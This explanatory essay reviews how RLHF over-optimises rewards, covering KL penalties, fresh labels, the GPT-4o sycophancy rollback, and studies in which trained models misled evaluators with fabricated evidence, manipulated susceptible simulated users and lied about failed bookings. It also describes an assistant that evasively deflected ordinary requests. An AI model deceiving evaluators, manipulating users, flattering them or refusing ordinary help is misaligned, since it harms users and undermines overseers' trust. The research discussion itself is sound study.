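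A bug in another run showed that a KL penalty can keep text fluent without stopping the policy from optimising the wrong reward. The bug reversed the sign of the reward, while the penalty still kept the policy close to natural language. Raters had instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the policy soon wrote nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent. Gradual training gives people time to correct a mistake only if someone is watching, and here the researchers were asleep and noticed the problem only after training had finished. They suggested that any rater should be able to stop a run that is going wrong.

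Anthropic's early assistant improved with almost no KL penalty. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the coefficient was 0.001 and the divergence was typically below 100 nats, so the penalty typically reduced the reward by less than 0.1 points. A 0.1-point difference between two responses changes a predicted 50–50 preference to about 52.5%. The team thought the penalty might be "wholly unnecessary".

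Over-optimisation still appeared when training went on long enough. The Anthropic team tested for it by splitting its comparisons in half, training a reward model on each half, and optimising a policy against one of them. The two models' scores for the policy stayed close for about 150,000 training samples, after which the model used in training scored it higher than the other did. Larger reward models were more robust. This test can reveal errors specific to one set of labels, including random ones, but not biases that both halves share, as the team acknowledged. Raters who compared versions of the assistant from different points in training also found large improvements, but these did not match the reward model's predictions. Stopping training in time probably did more than the penalty to limit how far the policy moved.

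### What fresh labels add

Collecting comparisons on the current policy's responses addresses gaps in the reward model's training data more directly than limiting policy updates does. When Ziegler and colleagues did this during training, raters preferred the resulting summaries to those of a policy trained on the same number of labels for the original model's responses. They preferred them by 64% to 36% for Reddit posts and 65% to 35% for news. (The paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit, which doesn't match its table of results.) In the two style tasks, fresh labels made almost no difference, and the policies trained on them won 50% and 52% of the comparisons.

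These results are less certain than they look. In the same set of Reddit comparisons, raters preferred a policy trained on 30,000 labels to one trained on 60,000 by 60% to 40%. Extra labels are unlikely to have made the summaries worse, so chance differences between training runs may be nearly as large as the apparent benefit of fresh labels. Repeating runs with human raters was expensive, and Ziegler and colleagues warned that a similar gap in their ROUGE scores might be mostly noise.

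Labelling during training also made quality control harder. By the time the labelling company identified a careless rater, the reward model might already have trained on some of that person's answers. In an earlier version of the system, raters gave scores from 1 to 10, which drifted during training as people adjusted to the policy's changing output. Comparisons avoid much of this problem because a rater judges all the options at the same time and by the same standard.

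Stiennon and colleagues collected labels in large batches and retrained their models between batches. They also trained the raters, answered their questions in a shared chat room and gave them regular feedback. The raters agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with one another. Raters preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter policy trained using these labels to the original human-written summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large trained only to imitate human summaries.

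The best evidence for fresh labels comes from Anthropic, which retrained its reward models and policies roughly every week. Raters clearly preferred the resulting assistants, but those assistants also had about 20% more data and better training settings. The company therefore ran a controlled experiment with two 52-billion-parameter policies, using the same settings and about 44,000 comparisons for each. One policy's reward model learned only from responses by the earliest assistants. The other policy's reward model learned from an even mixture of those responses, responses that an early reward model had selected as the best of several, and responses from assistants trained with RLHF. Raters clearly preferred the second policy.

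The new comparisons were harder to predict. A reward model trained on all the data predicted raters' choices 74% of the time for the earliest assistants, 70% for the selected responses and 67% for the RLHF-trained assistants. By that measure the newest labels looked the noisiest, probably because raters were choosing between two good responses. They were still useful because they covered the kinds of response that the policy was learning to produce, so a developer who kept only the most predictable labels could have discarded the most useful ones.

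The team worried that RLHF would make the responses too uniform to be informative, so it collected comparisons from several versions of the assistant at once. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) studies repeated rounds with simulated raters and still uses a KL penalty to train the policy.

### When raters reward the wrong thing

Fresh labels don't help when raters consistently prefer something the developers don't want. The summarisation policies that learned to copy whole sentences were trained with both fresh labels and a KL penalty. Raters liked copying so much that they preferred the output of a program that only copied the first three sentences over the trained policy's summaries, by 55% to 45% for Reddit and 60% to 40% for news.

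How much the policy copied depended heavily on the starting model. When Ziegler and colleagues trained the model to imitate human-written summaries before applying RLHF, it copied whole sentences only 6% of the time for Reddit and 30% for news, compared with 71% and 98% without the imitation stage. One likely reason is that the KL penalty now favoured text resembling human summaries. But only 11 of 30 Reddit summaries and 20 of 30 news summaries were accurate, compared with 26 and 29 for the policy that mostly copied. Raters preferred the mostly copying policy by 80% to 20% for Reddit and 74% to 26% for news.

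A tighter limit would therefore have been a poor fix for copying. Only 6 out of 30 summaries from the original model were accurate on each task, and staying close to it would have preserved those mistakes. Better instructions were more promising, since nobody had told raters to penalise copying. Stiennon and colleagues later checked that their policies were not just copying, but they had also changed the starting model, its size and the labelling process, so we can't tell which change mattered most.

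Early versions of the Anthropic assistant recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure, a problem that came from how the team had raters collect safety data. Raters tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the *more* harmful of two responses. The comparisons therefore taught the reward model what to avoid but contained few examples of a thoughtful answer to a harmful request. Evasion was easy to learn and scored well. The policy's harmlessness score rose to the top of the range found in the comparisons, while its helpfulness score stayed well within the normal range.

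The Anthropic team concluded that it had over-optimised for harmlessness and under-optimised for helpfulness in the same run. A single distance limit couldn't have fixed both problems, because tightening it would have reduced the evasive answers but also held back helpfulness. The team partly solved the problem by using more prompts that called for helpful answers. It also planned to ask raters to choose the best response to a harmful request instead of the worst.

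In these cases, researchers could recognise the bad behaviour once they looked. RLHF would be more dangerous if it taught models to make mistakes that people can't see, and Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used PPO to train one 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. They then asked 35 experienced readers to judge whether the answers were correct, with three minutes for each, and 10 programming students to judge the programs, with ten minutes for each.

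| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs judged correct, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model built for the task | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

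Evaluators approved more of the outputs after RLHF, but the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. In the first row, evaluators ended up wrong more often than if they had tossed a coin. The trained model became better at inventing plausible evidence and arguing consistently for a wrong answer. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators thought of.

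Random error in human labels can't explain the programming result, because the training reward used no human labels. A program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests for the problem. Wen and colleagues chose this rule to imitate how people check code. When they rewarded actual correctness instead, the outputs became more accurate and the rate of false approvals rose much less, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the result. They did not compare policies at different distances from the starting policy, but a very tight limit on policy updates would have sacrificed little correctness here, since training barely improved it.

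However, the experiment may be flawed. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) reviewed the code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and concluded that major bugs may explain much of the result. They thought the bugs made the training unrealistic and very prone to exploiting the reward. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They accept that optimising for human approval gives a model an incentive to mislead people, and dispute only whether this experiment shows it happening in ordinary RLHF. The human measurements may still show how badly people can misjudge the output of a model trained on a poor reward, but they are weak evidence about ordinary RLHF.

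### A simulation of users who are easy to exploit

Companies can also train models on ratings from their users, which are free to collect. It would be hard to test on real people whether this teaches a model to manipulate them, so Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, used language models to play the users and supply the feedback. They repeatedly trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with KTO, a method that learns from individual responses rated good or bad instead of comparisons between responses. The starting model had safety training and mostly behaved well. Within a few rounds, it was encouraging simulated users to take drugs or steal, and telling them that failed bookings had succeeded.

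At first, all the simulated users rewarded this behaviour. Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of users in the therapy conversations susceptible, so that the rest rewarded good advice. The model learned to recognise the susceptible users from background details in the conversation. It encouraged their harmful plans and treated almost everyone else appropriately.

If the 2% of bad feedback were random noise, it would matter little, since reward models can still learn a good deal when 30% of labels are wrong. But these errors all came from users whom the model could identify, and within that group the worse response is rated higher. Collecting more feedback therefore trains the model to exploit those users more reliably.

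A limit on the average distance would be easy to get around in the same way. If the policy moved 50 nats from its starting point with 2% of users and did not move with the rest, the average would be only one nat. A KL penalty on each response would work better because it applies in full to the harmful replies, though a large enough reward can still outweigh it.

Williams and colleagues tested two other remedies. Mixing in standard safety data had little effect, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Using another language model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings, but in the booking conversations the model stopped lying about failed bookings and learned to talk users out of booking. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often missed the problem, and when only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored no worse on them than the original.

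The researchers blame imperfect feedback rather than KTO, and a different training method gave similar results in early experiments. They expect ratings from paid raters to be harder to exploit, because the model usually knows nothing about the person who will judge its answer. It can learn tricks that work on raters in general but can't adapt them to one person.

It is still uncertain how large the danger is with real people. Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, and they admit that some of the situations were unrealistic. They also cited the human experiment by Wen and colleagues to support their results, but Carroll, who helped lead the simulation, later co-wrote the critique of that experiment. The simulation therefore has less human evidence behind it now than when it was published.

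### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter its users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI finished releasing it on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night the company changed ChatGPT's system prompt. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI said 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

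The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changes to memory, and newer data. Each change looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

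Random error is an unlikely cause, because with so many users, careless clicks should largely cancel out, while a shared liking for agreeable answers would remain. OpenAI acknowledged that user feedback sometimes favours agreement. OpenAI's mistake was to give this biased signal too much weight relative to the rewards that opposed it.

An invented example shows what a tighter distance limit could have done. Suppose the starting model gives a flattering and a frank reply equally often. The main reward scores flattery 1 point lower than frankness, and user feedback scores it 1.5 points higher. If the main reward has a weight of 70%, flattery loses by 0.25 points overall. If its weight falls to 55%, flattery wins by 0.125 points. The optimal policy under a KL penalty would then flatter users this often:

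| Weight of the main reward | Loose limit, $\beta = 0.1$ | Tight limit, $\beta = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 8% | 38% |
| 55% | 78% | 56% |

With the bad weights, the tight limit makes the model noticeably less sycophantic, though still more sycophantic than before training. With the good weights, it prevents training from removing most of the flattery. A limit weakens the effect of any reward the developers choose, so it reduces the harm from a wrong reward but also the benefit from a right one. Taking smaller steps towards the same policy would not have changed the results in either row.

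OpenAI first tested the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. But the test relied on measures such as thumbs-up ratings and side-by-side preferences, which probably shared the new reward's bias. The company's other automated evaluations also looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

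Afterwards, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to testers' impressions, and block releases over behavioural problems even when quantitative results were good. The post-mortem doesn't mention a KL penalty or any other limit on the size of updates, and it reports no comparison run, such as the same update without the thumbs-up signal or with a tighter limit. Without such a run, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the sycophancy came from the new signal, from the other changes in the release, or from training too far on the combined reward.
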